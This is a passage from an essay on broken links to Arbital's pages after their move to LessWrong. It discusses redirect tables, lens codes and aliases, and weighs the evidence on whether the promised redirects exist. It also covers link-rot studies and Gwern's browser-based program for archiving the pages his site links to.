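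Moving Arbital's pages to LessWrong didn't guarantee better archive copies. In 2020, LessWrong pages displayed badly in the Wayback Machine because their archived script sent requests to servers that didn't exist. GreaterWrong's pages and emmab's HTML files are easier to archive because the server's first response includes the text.

### What a redirect has to do

A redirect can repair a published link without help from the person who published it. The server at the old address replies with the new address, usually with status code 301, and the browser goes there automatically. For this to work, somebody must keep the old domain name and run a server that maps each page's old address to its new one.

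The GreaterWrong viewer kept Arbital's page names and lens codes, so readers can fix the old link to the dialogue by replacing `arbital.com` with `arbital.greaterwrong.com` in the address bar.

Whoever controlled arbital.com could have redirected the whole site to the viewer in the summer of 2019, but there is no sign that anyone considered it. Yudkowsky was still editing pages on the original site as late as November 2023, and a redirect would have interfered with that work.

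Page addresses on LessWrong's wiki contain `/w/` and a name. Redirecting Arbital links there requires a table that matches every old address to a new one, including the several forms of address Arbital used.

| Old address, after the site's name | What it identifies | What the redirect needs |
|---|---|---|
| `/p/solomonoff_induction/` | The main page, by its alias | The LessWrong page for that alias |
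| `/p/16x/Arbital_page/` | A page, by its permanent identifier | The LessWrong page for `16x`; the alias is only there for readers |
| `/p/solomonoff_induction/?l=1hh` | The dialogue, as a lens of the main page | The LessWrong tab or page for `1hh` |
| Any page in a private area | Text that was never public | Nothing, since LessWrong imported only public pages |

The lens codes are the easiest part to get wrong. If the server handled `/p/solomonoff_induction/` correctly but ignored `?l=1hh`, the reader would arrive at the main page, which the Alignment Forum now has as *Solomonoff induction* and which defines the theory in two dense paragraphs. A reader checking a quotation from the character Ashley would not find Ashley on that page, but no error message would appear and a link checker would report success.

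The lens code is also the most useful part of the address. Every lens was a page with its own identifier, so `1hh` is enough to find the dialogue even if the server can't parse the rest.

Aliases cause a different problem, because authors could change them. A link that used only an alias may predate a change, and a redirect table built from the final names wouldn't include the old alias. If another page later took that alias, the redirect would lead to the wrong subject. A careful table would need the old aliases as well as the current ones.

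Even with a complete table, some choices remain. LessWrong has two copies of the dialogue, Bensinger's 2021 post and a wiki page. The wiki page is closer to the Arbital version, but the discussion is under the post. The team promised redirects to "the corresponding pages on LessWrong", which presumably means the wiki.

Gwern is wary of redirects, which *Archiving URLs* calls "broken links in disguise". Some sites send every old address to their front page, which hides that the page is gone. Others set up accurate redirects after a move, then break them in a later move. The new version of a page may be substantially different or have lost its images. And if the owner lets the old domain expire, a spammer can buy it to get its visitors. Arbital's redirects would face this last risk for as long as people use the old links, because LessWrong can't redirect visitors from arbital.com if somebody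 else owns the domain.

### Whether the promised redirects exist

In *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, the team said it would redirect arbital.com links after Yudkowsky signed off. It noted in a footnote that this might take "non-trivial updates" to the new features and interface. The team gave no fixed timeline but hoped to finish within a few weeks.

It made sense to delay the redirects because, while the old site was up, Yudkowsky could compare an original page with its imported version and ask for changes. After a redirect, ordinary visitors can no longer see the original.

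Neither the team nor Yudkowsky seems to have announced that the redirects went live. In July 2026, about seventeen months later, the announcement still described them as future work. This is only weak evidence that they don't exist, because people often finish a job without updating the original announcement.

However, there is some weak evidence that arbital.com was redirecting to an address under LessWrong's domain by mid-2026. Gwern's page on hybrid forums and wikis quotes Habryka's 2024 remark about Arbital's decay, and by June 2026 the word "Arbital" in that quotation linked to `arbital.lesswrong.com`. The original link probably led to arbital.com, because LessWrong hadn't imported anything when Habryka made the remark. Gwern's practice is to replace redirected links with their destinations, which may be what happened here.

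Alternatively, somebody may have changed the link by hand, or the team may have moved the old site to that address to keep it available. The link in the quotation is to the site as a whole, so even if arbital.com's front page redirects, the individual pages may not. Gwern's website still has a rule for handling arbital.com addresses, but the rule could easily have been left in place after those addresses stopped working.

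The dialogue's old address may therefore now lead to the dialogue, the main page, LessWrong's front page or an error. Nobody has published a list of the Arbital addresses that still fail in 2026. If the redirects are in place, the links most likely to fail are those that contain lens codes, use abandoned aliases, or point to pages that editors had deleted before the import.

A short program could check this by requesting every original page address in emmab's records and comparing the title of each page it reaches with the title in the record. It would have to send its requests slowly, or it could overload whatever is left of the old server.

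There is more recent evidence that several replacement addresses worked. The Alignment Forum's main page on Solomonoff induction was online in November 2026. Arbital's list of pages by editor was online at obormot.net in March 2026, so the static copy was still available at least a year after the import.

### What the failures cost readers

The best-documented harm is a few failed visits, including one to the dialogue in 2019. A second commenter confirmed that emmab's first scrape also lacked it, and thanked the first commenter for mentioning "that very interesting dialogue", which they apparently hadn't known about. Another person browsed the scrape and reported finding "a lot of good stuff" that they hadn't known about either. In 2025, a commenter on the import looked forward to reading Arbital "without bugs".

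These comments come from people who cared enough to visit a post about Arbital. Many more readers probably clicked a link in some other post, saw a blank page and closed the tab without commenting. Nobody published figures for failed requests, so any total would be a guess.

When a link breaks, readers usually search the site for the page's title, but Arbital's faulty search made this difficult. They could still use an ordinary search engine, which might have led them to one of the copies.

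After Bensinger reposted the dialogue, a LessWrong moderator curated it, praising it as accessible despite its great length, and readers argued about it in detail. This reception suggests that readers had missed the dialogue even though it had been public for years. But Arbital's slowness doesn't fully explain the earlier lack of discussion, because LessWrong also had a much larger audience.

There is no documented case of a scholar or journalist trying and failing to check a citation to Arbital, but it very likely happened, given how often links in academic work fail. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* reviews a study which found that 23% of the references in a set of theses no longer worked and that about half showed content drift. Either problem could have affected an Arbital citation in a thesis.

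Writers could avoid the trouble by linking to the GreaterWrong viewer instead. The clearest written rule for this is in *LinkArchive.hs*, the documentation for part of the program that builds Gwern's website. When a page there links to arbital.com, the program also prepares an arbital.greaterwrong.com address for the preview that pops up over the link. According to the documentation, this is because GreaterWrong's pages work better inside pop-ups, not because Arbital's links were broken. The preview also lets readers see the text without waiting for arbital.com.

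Arbital's broken links were not unusual. The Pew Research Center found that 38% of web pages that existed in 2013 were no longer accessible by October 2023. *The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving* (2026) uses this figure to argue that archiving should be part of ordinary website maintenance. If the rate was steady, a little under 5% of the remaining pages disappeared each year.

*Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) compared fifteen crawls of German university websites between 2013 and 2021, and estimated that about 27% of addresses turned over each year. At that rate, only about 4% would be left after ten years, against Pew's 62%. The two studies covered different parts of the web and measured different things. An address can drop out of a crawl because no other page links to it any more, yet still open for a reader who has saved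 it. Pew's figure is closer to what someone clicking an old link would experience.

Arbital doesn't fit either measurement well. Its pages all depended on one server, so they tended to become unavailable together rather than a few at a time. The site was probably still running in October 2023, since Yudkowsky edited a page there the following month. A survey that checked only whether pages were accessible might have counted Arbital's links as working, even if readers had to wait half a minute for the text.

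### Saving a page before its link breaks

Writers can't control the servers that host the pages they link to, but they can save copies in advance. Robust Links, a method for scholarly work, involves archiving a page when citing it and adding machine-readable details to the link, so that readers can reach either the live page or the saved copy. This would have helped with an Arbital page only if the archive had captured the text as well as the frame.

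Gwern has done something similar for an entire website. In 2011 the site had around 6,800 outgoing links, about 2,200 of them to sites other than Wikipedia, and Gwern wanted them to work until 2070. Even if only 3% of links broke each year, each link would have about a one in six chance (0.97^59) of lasting those 59 years, and fewer than 400 of the 2,200 would still work. Gwern therefore wrote a program that ran in the background, downloaded a copy of each page, and asked the Internet Archive to save one too.

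The early version used wget, a download tool that doesn't run JavaScript. Gwern accepted this because most of the content worth keeping was static. Arbital would have been an exception, and a wget copy of the dialogue page might well have been missing the dialogue's text.

The current system opens each page in a real browser, waits for its scripts to finish, and saves the result as a single HTML file. This suits a site like Arbital much better. The program times out after 200 seconds, which would have allowed for even the 30-second waits that readers reported in 2017. By 2023 it had saved more than 14,000 pages, totaling about 47 gigabytes.

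The program skips more than 800 groups of addresses, including Wikipedia, which Gwern trusts to stay online, and video sites, which it can't copy this way. It automatically copies only links that it first found within the past 60 days. If a link waits in the queue for longer, Gwern has to add it by hand.
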